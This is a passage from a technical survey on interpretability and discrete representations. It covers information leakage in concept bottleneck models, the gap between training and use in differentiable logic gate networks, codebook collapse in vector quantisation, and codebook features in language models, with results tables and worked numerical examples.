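Setting "fur" to 1 in this classifier erases the difference between the two scores, so a correct concept value can make the predicted label worse. Havasi and colleagues looked for this effect when computing a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", and when identifying 200 bird species from 112 concepts. In both tasks, the full list of concepts was enough to determine the label. The table gives accuracy in percent. A prediction of the concepts counts as correct only if every concept is right.

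| Model | Patients: concepts | Patients: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

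With λ = 0.01, the joint model predicted the correct species for 82.1% of the birds but predicted all the concepts correctly for only 0.1%. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the soft models trained jointly or in sequence got worse, and they still mislabelled examples when given every true concept.

Corrections improved both the hard models and the soft model with independent training. That soft model's label predictor had trained on true concept labels of zero or one, so it could not have learned to use extra information encoded in the probabilities. Harmful leakage therefore occurs only when the label predictor trains on soft scores.

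The comparison on birds somewhat favours the hard models because they trained for longer (150 or 200 epochs, against 60) and their label predictor had a hidden layer, while the soft models used a linear one.

### What hard concepts lose

Hard concepts lose little accuracy when the list of concepts is good. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports accuracies of 67.3% for a hard model and 67.5% for a soft one on the same birds, and 68.8% and 69.6% on CIFAR-10. The gap widens when concepts are missing. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the 112 bird concepts and used a decision tree as the label predictor. The hard model scored 46.5%, a soft one trained in sequence scored 55.6%, and an ordinary network without concepts scored 84.4%.

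Havasi and colleagues identify a further cause, which applies even when the concept list is complete. Concept predictors usually treat concepts as independent of one another given the input. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, never both, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. Drawing the two labels separately produces both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter, so half of the draws describe impossible animals. A label predictor that receives the soft scores can learn what the pair (0.5, 0.5) means, but one that receives hard concepts gets only the individual draws.

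Hard concepts aren't necessarily meaningful either. Mahinpei and colleagues invented concepts by drawing random flat boundaries through the space of images and recording which side each image fell on. They then predicted whether each digit (0, 1, 6 or 7) was odd or even.

| Random concepts | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

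A model with 100 meaningless hard concepts was right 78% of the time. This isn't leakage by the definition above, because the hard concepts carry the information. But accurate labels from hard concepts don't prove that the concepts are relevant. Accuracy with hard concepts levelled off early, possibly because all the random coefficients were positive, so each concept mostly measured the amount of ink in the image.

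*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart for images that a network has already encoded as d-dimensional vectors. If flat boundaries can separate the classes, a number of random concepts proportional to d will very probably preserve the separation. The paper's remedy is to arrange the concepts in a tree of m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. The same result would then require about m times as many random concepts.

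### Attempts to recover the accuracy

Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep one legitimate use of soft scores, expressing doubt. They left dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, on after training, so each run of the concept predictor gives a slightly different result. They rounded every result to 0 or 1 before averaging, so a concept that comes out as "present" in seven runs out of ten gets 0.7. An input far from the boundary between "present" and "absent" gets the same rounded value in every run, so its average is 0 or 1 whatever its exact distance.

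| Task | Soft | Hard | Average of hard results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to label | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| Odd or even, relevant digits removed | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Clusters overlap slightly for one label | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.595 |
| Clusters overlap fully for one label | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |

The averages removed the suspicious accuracy in the first two rows and recovered most of the accuracy the hard model had lost in the last row. Averaging the probabilities without rounding them didn't help; accuracy in the first row was 0.837.

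In the last two tasks, however, the label is related to how uncertain the concept is, not to whether it is present. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, the gain from 0.519 to 0.952 is leakage. Lockhart and colleagues consider it desirable because a person can understand "the model is unsure about this concept". Mutual information alone can't distinguish this understandable extra information from a hidden code.

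Havasi and colleagues dealt with impossible combinations by using an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one after another, each from the input and the concepts already drawn. If the model has drawn "fur", it can then give "scales" a probability of zero. This raised label accuracy on birds from 79.5% to 81.7%, close to the best soft model. The share of birds with every concept correct rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. The reported epoch times imply that training on birds took about 4.6 hours, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

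For incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 of them for birds. These units have no labels to learn from, so the gradient problem returns, and they used REINFORCE to train them. The side channel closed the accuracy gap to the joint soft model, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. But nothing ensures that a person can interpret the discrete code that the extra units learn.

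**Trees with limited leakage.** Ragkousis and Parbhoo use soft scores only where the hard concepts don't separate examples any further. They first train a decision tree on the true concepts. For each leaf, the group of examples at the end of a path, they then train a smaller tree that can also use the soft scores of the concepts on that path. The smaller tree has the same minimum number of examples per leaf as the main tree, so any new split is due to the soft scores. They estimate the leakage from the drop in entropy at that split.

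In one case, the hard concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The smaller tree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can see this rule and decide whether to trust it. But with 45 concepts, accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 47.4%, about a tenth of the improvement from a fully soft tree.

**Latent classes.** Park models the dependence between concepts with a mixture:

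p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | k, x)

Each latent class k stands for a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, and a softmax gate computes the weights πₖ from the image. The training loss includes the negative logarithm of this sum, which has the same form as the likelihood loss of 1991. When a user corrects a concept, the model multiplies each class's weight by the probability that the class gives to the corrected value, then rescales the weights to add to one, much like the posterior in that loss.

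Suppose portraits fall into two equally likely classes, dressed-up and plain. Earrings and a necklace each have a probability of 0.9 in the dressed-up class and 0.1 in the plain one. Before any correction, the probability of a necklace is 0.5. If a user confirms the earrings, the probability of the dressed-up class rises to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In a standard model, the correction would leave the probability of a necklace at 0.5.

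The label predictor still receives only zeros and ones. On birds, Park's model reached 72.4% accuracy, about five points above both the hard and the soft baseline. It was also the most accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, beating the soft baseline by 1.9 and 0.7 points. This is the best evidence so far that hard concepts needn't reduce accuracy. The result depends on a reasonably complete list of concepts, because latent classes capture how the known concepts occur together and can't replace a concept that nobody listed.

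Other work keeps the scores soft but limits what they can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the mutual information between inputs and concepts, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy for both concepts and labels. Alshami and colleagues compared five supervised designs and found that soft concepts leaked more than hard ones, but that aiming for higher concept accuracy reduced the leakage. Hard models often lost accuracy on the label and were difficult to optimise. Apart from leakage, they found that the parts of the image that influenced a concept's score often didn't match the part that the concept describes.

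### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If the list lacks "scales", a model without leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information the list omits and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept.

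Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a loss term that measures the label error after every named concept has been set to its true value. The label predictor then has to use corrected concepts well, and the other units have to carry whatever information the concepts lack. Concept embedding models have a similar safeguard because they are trained with random corrections. Correcting a concept in these models replaces one vector with another that still depends on the image, so it doesn't erase the extra information.

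The main test used 22 bird concepts and a model with 500 additional unnamed units. This model's label accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained soft model, which leaks very little. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model responded better to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label predictor. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the low-leakage model shared. Without the extra loss term, the two models shared only 2.01.

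This is strong evidence that corrections can still be useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable. The five largest weights show which units matter most individually, but not how much 500 unnamed units contribute together, and the gain of 26 points suggests that they contribute a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This isn't quite right for a hard model, because its label follows entirely from the listed concepts, so the explanation is complete even when the label is wrong. Whether a complete explanation is worth the lost accuracy depends on the use. The side channel of Havasi and colleagues lets the user decide case by case, because the model can also predict without the channel.

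## Logic gate networks: training with blends, running with single gates

A soft concept score can carry information in its values between 0 and 1, and rounding destroys that information. A logic gate network can have the same kind of loss at every node. These networks consist entirely of logic gates such as AND and OR, and training determines which gate each node becomes. During training, a node is usually a blend of all the gates it could become, but the finished network keeps only one gate per node.

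### How the gates learn

Each node receives two values from the previous layer and applies one of 16 gates. There are 16 because two binary inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each. The gates include XOR (true if exactly one input is true), gates that copy or negate one input regardless of the other, and two that always output 0 or always output 1. The wiring is usually random and stays fixed. The nodes in the last layer are divided into one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

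Logic gate networks are efficient because computer hardware is itself made of logic gates, but finding the right gate for each node is difficult. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, calculate that a network with six layers of 64,000 nodes has about 10⁴⁶²³⁸² possible assignments of gates.

Petersen and others made gradient descent possible in 2022 with two changes. They replaced each gate with a formula that accepts any value between 0 and 1, for example

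AND: ab

OR: a + b − ab

XOR: a + b − 2ab

Each node also has 16 scores, which a softmax turns into weights for a blend of all 16 gates. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

### Hedging in numbers

Suppose a node has narrowed its choice to two gates. For the current input, one outputs 0 and has a weight of 0.45, and the other outputs 1 and has a weight of 0.55. The node outputs 0.55 in training and 1 in use. Swapping the weights would change its output only slightly in training, to 0.45, but would change it from 1 to 0 in use.

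Later layers adapt to the 0.55, a value that no single gate can produce from yes-or-no inputs. If one class has 100 such nodes in its group, and another has 70 nodes that output 1 and 30 that output 0, the second class wins 70 to 55 in training. In use, each of the first class's 100 nodes outputs 1, so the first class wins 100 to 70.

A network can hedge even when each node gives almost all its weight to one gate. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that such a network can reach the lowest possible training loss and still fail when each node keeps only its top gate. For example, suppose the outputs of 1,000 nodes should add up to 10, and each node gives a weight of 0.99 to the constant 0 and 0.01 to the constant 1. The blended outputs add up to exactly 10, but the finished network outputs 0. A network of single gates with ten nodes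 set to 1 and the rest to 0 would be perfect, but the weights don't indicate this solution.

Gerlach also fixed individual nodes to their top gate while the rest of the network stayed blended, and measured how the loss changed. The entropy of a node's weights, which measures how evenly they are spread across gates, predicted the change poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.45 in any layer and close to zero in some. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss predicted it much better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

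### Selection gap and computation gap

Kim splits the accuracy lost between training and use into two parts. Kim tests the same network three times: as it runs in training, with each blend replaced by its top gate, and with those gates' continuous formulas also replaced by Boolean logic. The drop from the first test to the second is the selection gap, and the drop from the second to the third is the computation gap.

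Wright (2023), in *∂𝔹 nets*, gives an example of the second gap. If both inputs are 0.6, the AND formula gives 0.36, which rounds to false. Rounding the inputs first gives true AND true, which is true. This gap disappears when the network's inputs are all exactly 0 or 1, because a single gate then also outputs exactly 0 or 1. Kim therefore ran the main experiments on images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with every pixel set to black or white, which leaves only the selection gap.

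For a single node, the difference between the training output and the output of the top gate is at most

(1 − w) · D

where w is the weight of the top gate and D is the largest difference between that gate's output and any other gate's. In the example with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the limit is 0.45 × 1, which is exactly the difference between 0.55 and 1. The limit applies to each node separately, and small differences can add up. In the example with 1,000 nodes, each node is off by only 0.01, but the total is off by 10.

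### Crossing the forward pass with noise

Earlier work had reduced the gap with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which combines a hard forward pass with random noise on the scores. To separate the effects of these two, Kim trained networks with a soft or a hard forward pass, each with and without noise. The networks had six layers, with 64,000 nodes per layer for the digits and 128,000 for CIFAR-10, whose photographs Kim also converted to zeros and ones. The table gives selection gaps in percentage points. A peak is the largest gap after warm-up, and T is the temperature.

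| Forward pass | Digits, peak at T = 2 | Digits, final at T = 2 | Digits, peak at T = 1 | CIFAR-10, peak at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 24 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Soft with noise | 40 | 2.1 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard with noise | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a hard forward pass and no noise, the gap is zero by construction, because the network runs the same gates in training and in use. With noise, the network sometimes runs a gate other than the top one in training, so a small gap remains until the weights are concentrated on one gate.

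Without noise, soft selection had a large gap only at the highest temperature and with the deepest network Kim tested. With noise, large gaps also appeared at T = 1 and in shallower networks. At T = 2, the gap on the digits peaked at 23 points with four layers and 35 with five. These gaps were mostly temporary, appearing partway through training and nearly closing by the end. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which the network first learns a smooth blend and later converges to single gates. Yousefi and colleagues also measured small final gaps for soft training in a six-layer network, at 0.17 points on handwritten digits and 1.31 on CIFAR-10.

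Soft selection can settle on single gates when trained without noise. At T = 1, the top weight in Kim's soft networks without noise averaged 75% to 96%, depending on the layer, compared with 84% to 93% for the hard forward pass and only 45% to 66% for soft networks with noise. Kim concludes that noise, more than blending alone, enables hedging. This fits the results on digits but not on CIFAR-10, where noise reduced the peak gap at T = 2 from 9 points to 0.4.

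### Temperature and the backward pass

Soft selection can't simply use a low temperature to close the gap between the blend and the single gate, because a low temperature also weakens the blend's gradient. Suppose two gates output 1 and 0, and the first has a score 1 higher than the second. Lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.1 reduces the gap from 0.27 to 0.00005, but it also reduces the blend's derivative with respect to the first score from 0.20 to 0.0005.

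With a hard forward pass, the temperature affects only the straight-through gradient in the backward pass, because dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which one is largest. In the example, a hard forward pass with a backward temperature of 1 has no gap and keeps the derivative of 0.20. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already used separate temperatures in logic gate networks, low in the forward pass and high in the backward pass. Its networks ended up using the 16 gates more evenly than the alternatives did.

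A hard forward pass doesn't prevent the gradient from fading if the backward temperature is low. It only makes it possible to keep that temperature high at no cost to the gap. Kim's method for doing this automatically is called Confidence-Adaptive Gradient Estimation (CAGE). It averages the top weight over all nodes to get a confidence c, smooths it over time, and sets the backward temperature to

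T = 3 − 2.5 · (c − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16)

The temperature is 3 when all 16 gates have equal weight, 2.5 at a confidence of 0.25, and about 0.77 at a confidence of 0.9. Gradients therefore reach many gates early in training and concentrate on the leading ones later.

The next table shows the lowest and highest accuracy of the finished networks over five temperature settings from 0.05 to 2.

| Method | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
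|---|---|---|
| Soft | 97.2–98.3 | 50.7–58.2 |
| Soft with noise | 85.6–97.8 | 52.6–58.0 |
| Hard | 97.1–98.2 | 50.9–58.1 |
| Hard with noise | 51.0–98.3 | 18.9–58.4 |
| Hard, CAGE | 98.1–98.1 | 57.6–58.1 |
| Hard with noise, CAGE | 98.2–98.3 | 58.0–58.6 |

The hard method with noise lost 47 points on the digits at the lowest temperature, because almost all of the gradient went to whichever gate the noise had picked. With the noise still on, these networks were right about 11% of the time, no better than guessing among ten digits. Removing the noise after training raised accuracy to 51%.

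CAGE with a hard forward pass and no noise reached over 98% accuracy on the digits and 58% on CIFAR-10, with no selection gap. Its results barely depend on the temperature setting, as expected for a method that chooses its own temperature. The best soft networks were just as accurate. On this evidence, a hard forward pass with an adaptive temperature saves tuning but doesn't produce a better circuit than well-tuned soft training. Kim also found that the hard method without noise converged in about 500 iterations, while the soft method with noise took 15,000 to 38,000.

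Gerlach later compared CAGE with other methods on CIFAR-10, using convolutional logic gate networks, which apply the same small circuit at many positions in an image. The table gives the accuracy of the finished networks in percent.

| Training method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends until the end | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |
| All nodes fixed to one gate partway | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |
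| Nodes fixed gradually | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| CAGE | 63.32 | 68.23 | 59.98 | 71.05 |

CAGE beat fully soft training on three of the four networks, but starting with blends and switching to single gates partway through did better on all four. Switching all the nodes at once worked about as well as timing the switch separately for each node. The hybrid training for attention, which also went from soft to hard, had a similar advantage.

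### Does the noise help by smoothing the loss?

Yousefi and colleagues explain the success of straight-through Gumbel-softmax differently. In networks with 12 layers of 256,000 nodes, trained on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the gap by 98% compared with soft training and reached the same accuracy 4.5 times as fast. Soft training left 49.81% of the nodes about as undecided as they had been before training, while the method left none in that state.

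Their explanation is that noise smooths the loss. Adding random noise to the scores means training on the average loss in a neighbourhood of the current scores, and for a soft forward pass they show that

average loss ≈ loss + (π²/12T²) · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, adds up the curvature of the loss along each score, after division by the temperature. Minimising the average therefore favours flat regions, where small changes to the scores matter little. Replacing each blend with its top gate should then do less damage too. As a check, they estimated the curvature of trained networks and found that it fell at lower temperatures, as the formula suggests.

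Kim objects that the formula assumes a blend of gates in the forward pass, whereas the method runs a single gate. The approximation also omits terms of order 1/T³. These are small at high temperatures, but the smoothing is weak there too. At low temperatures, where the smoothing should be strong, the omitted terms may be larger than the one the formula keeps.

Three comparisons help to separate the explanations:

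- **Hard, without noise.** This had no selection gap in Kim's experiments, so noise isn't necessary for closing it.
- **Noise, soft against hard.** On the digits at T = 2, the same noise came with a peak gap of 40 points for the soft forward pass and about 1 point for the hard one. If noise alone closed the gap, both should be small. But Kim had only three runs per method, the soft results varied widely, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.093).
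- **Soft, with and without noise.** Yousefi and colleagues found that noise alone reduced the gap and sped up training on CIFAR-10. Adding the hard forward pass reduced the gap further but slowed convergence slightly. Kim's CIFAR-10 results at T = 2 also show a smaller gap with noise, while the results on digits show a larger one.

The hard forward pass is therefore the only one of the two that guarantees closing the gap. Smoothing may still contribute to faster training and to the smaller gap on CIFAR-10, but it can't be the whole explanation.

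The two groups also disagree about low temperatures. Yousefi and colleagues saw no collapse with the hard, noisy method on CIFAR-10. Final accuracy was 56.4% at T = 0.05 and 54.6% at T = 0.01. But their networks needed 602,000 and 972,000 iterations, respectively, to come within one percentage point of their best accuracy, while Kim's CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 60,000. The collapse Kim found may therefore be very slow learning rather than permanent failure, although the networks and other training settings also differed.

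### When an equal blend blocks the gradient

Soft selection usually lets gradients flow easily, but in deep logic gate networks it can block them. The 16 gates form eight pairs of opposites, such as AND and NAND. The outputs of each pair add up to 1, so an equal blend of all 16 gates is 8/16, or 0.5, whatever the inputs are. A node with equal weights therefore passes no information forward and no gradient back to earlier layers.

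Kim (2026) proves this in *Fitting Multilinear Polynomials for Logic Gate Networks* and extends the result to nearly equal weights. With typical random starting weights, each layer passes on at most about 0.72 of the gradient, and twelve layers together pass on at most about 0.02. A single gate that depends on an input doesn't have this problem, because changing that input flips the output for at least one value of the other input.

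In the experiments, soft blending lost 37.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the networks had 12 layers. The effect may depend on training time, since Yousefi and colleagues trained a soft 12-layer network that did learn and was still improving after 48 hours. Cancellation could also explain why so many of that network's nodes stayed undecided, particularly in the early layers, which are furthest from the loss function.

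The remedy doesn't have to be a hard forward pass. Every two-input gate can be written as

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

with four whole-number coefficients, so AND is (0, 0, 0, 1) and XOR is (0, 1, 1, −2). Kim trains these four numbers directly in place of the 16 scores. One version rounds them to the nearest gate in the forward pass. Another blends all 16 gates, giving more weight to those whose coefficients are closer. With six layers, the blended version scored 58.97% on CIFAR-10 and the rounded one 56.02%. The gap between training and use was at most 0.2 points on the main datasets, and 12 layers reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.5 points.

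In the rounded version, c₃, the coefficient that distinguishes AND from OR, is hard to train because its gradient is multiplied by ab, which is 0 for three quarters of the input combinations. With blending, every example helps train c₃. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces both the vanishing gradients and the errors from switching to single gates to the way nodes represent their gates. So the representation of the gates can matter as much as whether the choice among them is soft or hard.

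### Soft networks that convert without loss

Other researchers remove the gap by choosing different formulas for the gates. If AND is the smaller of its inputs and OR the larger, rounding before or after the gate gives the same result. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.6, AND gives 0.6, which rounds to true, as it should. However, only one of the two inputs receives a gradient, so Wright adds a small correction that depends on all the inputs but never moves the result across 0.5.

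Bizzaro and Daniele, in *Logic of Hypotheses*, apply this idea to the selection itself. Their method adjusts the weights so that exactly one is above 0.5, and a choice among options Φᵢ becomes

maxᵢ min(wᵢ, Φᵢ)

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4, and the options output 0, 1 and 1. The result is 0.45, which rounds to 0, the output of the first option. In a weighted sum, several lower-weighted options can together outweigh the top one, but here they can't push the result above 0.5 even if they all output 1. The rounded network therefore makes the same decisions as the soft one throughout training. Training with this kind of logic tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so Bizzaro and Daniele also add noise to the scores to improve the search.

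### The same gap in architecture search

Differentiable Architecture Search (DARTS), a method from 2019, uses soft selection to design ordinary neural networks. Each connection blends several candidate operations, such as a convolution or a skip connection that copies its input. After the search, developers keep only the operation with the largest weight on each connection. The search tested these operations only as parts of a blend, so the finished network can perform worse than expected from the search.

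With DARTS, developers can reduce the gap by retraining the chosen architecture. Retraining doesn't correct a poor choice of operations, though, and DARTS tends to choose too many skip connections. Yousefi and colleagues note that logic gate networks can't be retrained in this way because gates have no parameters of their own. Gerlach cites work from 2021 showing that an operation's weight need not reflect how much it contributes to accuracy. The method proposed there instead selects operations by measuring how performance changes when the network is altered. Like the weights in soft attention, the weights in a blend are an unreliable measure of importance.

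### What a person can read in the finished circuit

Unlike the nodes of an ordinary network, each node in a finished logic gate network has a named function, and anyone can trace why it output 0 or 1 for a given input. Developers can also use formal verification to prove that the circuit has a certain property for all possible inputs, as *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes for networks of this kind.

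Understanding what the circuit has learned is much harder. Kim's six-layer network for digits has 384,000 gates, and the 12-layer network of Yousefi and colleagues has about three million. The smaller network scores each class using 6,400 output nodes, each of which can depend on up to 64 pixels. A complete truth table for one of these nodes could have 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 billion billion. Knowing that a node computes XOR doesn't reveal what its two inputs stand for, and training doesn't require them to stand for anything a person could name.

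The random wiring makes this worse, because a node has to combine whichever two signals it receives. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a later design that also learns the connections and the thresholds that turn continuous inputs into zeros and ones. Bizzaro and Daniele consider logic gate networks less readable than their own formulas because the gates are deeply nested and come in 16 types. Their formulas use only AND, OR and NOT, and training selects which parts to keep.

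Even a small circuit's computation can be explained in more than one way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted 56 formulas of depth three that compute XOR, four of which were consistent with the internal values of one small neural network. In a logic gate network, the formula being run is known, but nothing in training favors the one that a person would find easiest to follow.

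## Codebooks and sparse autoencoders: discrete choices inside the representation

In a logic gate network, the hard choice determines what each node computes. A hard choice can also apply to activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. Vector quantisation replaces an activation vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a learned list of K vectors called the codebook. Later layers receive one of only K possible vectors, which a person could in principle list and label.

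### Vector quantisation in two dimensions

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, used vector quantisation inside an autoencoder. An encoder turns the input into a vector z, the quantiser finds the nearest code

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²

and a decoder reconstructs the input from eₖ alone. The argmin blocks the gradient just as an argmax does. Since z and eₖ have the same number of dimensions, they used the simplest straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's input to z unchanged.

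The codes themselves get no gradient from the reconstruction error this way, so the loss has two more terms:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − eₖ‖² + β‖z − sg(eₖ)‖²

Here sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The middle term pulls the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the code, which keeps the output from drifting away from codes that train more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results.

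Suppose the codes are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the encoder outputs z = (3, 1). The squared distances are 10, 2 and 18, so the decoder receives (4, 0). Let the gradient of the reconstruction error at that code be (1, −2) and the step size 0.1. If z could move freely, the copied gradient would shift it by (−0.1, +0.2) and the commitment loss would shift it by (+0.05, −0.05). Together they would move z to (2.95, 1.15). The chosen code moves to (3.8, 0.2), and the other two stay where they are. If the reconstruction error keeps pushing z up and to the left, (0, 4) may become the nearest code and be chosen instead.

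The hard choice reduced quality only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the quantised autoencoder needed 4.67 bits per dimension (lower is better), compared with 4.51 for a continuous autoencoder and 5.14 for an earlier method.

Van den Oord and colleagues tried a soft version, blending the codes and gradually hardening the blend, but when they trained from scratch, the decoder always learned to invert the blend, so no quantisation took place. In the example, blends of the three codes can reach every point in the triangle between them, so the weights can pass on both coordinates of z exactly, much as soft concept scores can carry information beyond the concept.

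Blending can still be useful once hard selection has shaped the codebook. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that compresses spans of text into vectors and predicts the next vector as a weighted combination of codes learned by vector quantisation. The model splits each vector into S segments with N codes each, which allows Nˢ combinations, so four segments with 100 codes each would give 100 million.

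### Codebook collapse

In the example, only the chosen code moved. A code that is never nearest to any output never learns, which is the same collapse that happens with gates. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ten codes and two targets in a plane. Two codes move to the targets and the other eight stay where they are.

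Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Stationarity* that codes can die even if they start in ideal positions. Every training step shifts the encoder's outputs for all inputs, but only the codes chosen in that step move with them. When an input next appears, its output may be closer to a different code, leaving its old code without further updates. Larger batches should reduce the problem because more codes move at each step, and reconstruction did improve with batch size in their experiments.

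The usual remedies are:

- **Moving averages.** Each code follows a running average of the outputs assigned to it.
- **Resets.** Training moves an unused code to where recent outputs lie.
- **Fewer dimensions.** The encoder's outputs and the codes overlap more easily in a small space, but each code can then hold less.
- **Moving all codes together.** The method of Zhu and colleagues, SimVQ, freezes a random codebook C and learns a matrix W that transforms it, so the codes in use are the rows of CW.

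In SimVQ, updating the chosen code cₖ also moves every other code cⱼ by an amount proportional to the inner product of cⱼ and cₖ. As a result, no code permanently stops being updated, even though only one is active at a time.

Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column shows rFID, which measures the difference between the statistics of reconstructed and original images, so lower is better.

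| Method | Dimensions | Codes | Codes used | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128 | 65,536 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving averages | 128 | 65,536 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| Fewer dimensions | 8 | 65,536 | 100% | 2.63 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 65,536 | 100% | 2.24 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 262,144 | 100% | 1.99 |

The plain method used only about 900 of its 65,536 codes. Gumbel-softmax doesn't reliably keep codes in use either. According to Zhu and colleagues, the image generator DALL-E used it to activate most codes during training, but only a small subset was used afterwards.

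Lu and colleagues also update the codes that were not chosen. One of their methods pulls every code towards the encoder's output, with a weight that falls with distance, and narrows the range of this pull as training goes on. The forward pass is hard throughout, while the codebook updates start soft and become hard.

Using all the codes doesn't guarantee a good codebook. Lu and colleagues tested codebooks of 8,912 codes, each with 64 dimensions, on pictures of faces. Moving averages, SimVQ and their own second method all used every code, but the rFID scores were 19.39, 14.37 and 13.70 respectively. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) notes that a codebook can have 100% usage while one code receives nearly all the inputs. On the paper's measure of evenness, one fully used codebook scored 10.00 and another scored 1.02.

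Collapse remains a practical problem. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) calls it a longstanding challenge that can be especially severe in large codebooks. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that two older remedies, resetting inactive codes and reducing the dimensions from 64 to 16, still improved accuracy.

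### Codebook features in language models

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put codebooks inside language models to make the activations easier to interpret. Each codebook replaces an activation with the unweighted sum of the k codes most similar to it by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so each code is either fully on or fully off. With 10,000 codes, one active code can carry 14 bits and eight can carry 91, whereas a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can carry 16,384.

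In attention layers, each attention head had its own codebook, placed just before the head's output joined the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. In feedforward layers, which process each position separately, the codebook came after the layer and before its output joined the residual stream. The residual stream stayed continuous. Tamkin and colleagues started from pretrained models and fine-tuned the models and codebooks together with a straight-through estimator.

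The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly. The small model had one layer and 21 million parameters and trained on children's stories. The large one had 24 layers and 410 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Small (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no codebook | 59.27 | 50.52 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 57.91 | 46.68 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | – | 48.44 |
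| Feedforward codebooks, k = 100 | 59.47 | 42.47 |
| Feedforward codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 each | – | 48.46 |

The large model with k = 8 lost 3.8 points, which is modest for such a tight bottleneck but still considerable, since a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks scored 46.75%.

#### Are single codes easier to read than neurons?

Tamkin and colleagues first tested this on sequences with known hidden states. A random process moved between 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors, and a four-layer network received only the digits of the state numbers. Its feedforward layers had 128 dimensions, too few to give each of the 686 combinations of a state and a following digit its own neuron. In the later layers, some codes responded to one particular state, with an average precision (the share of activations that were correct) of 97.1%. The best single neuron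 for each state, set to detect the same share of cases, had an average precision of 70.5%.

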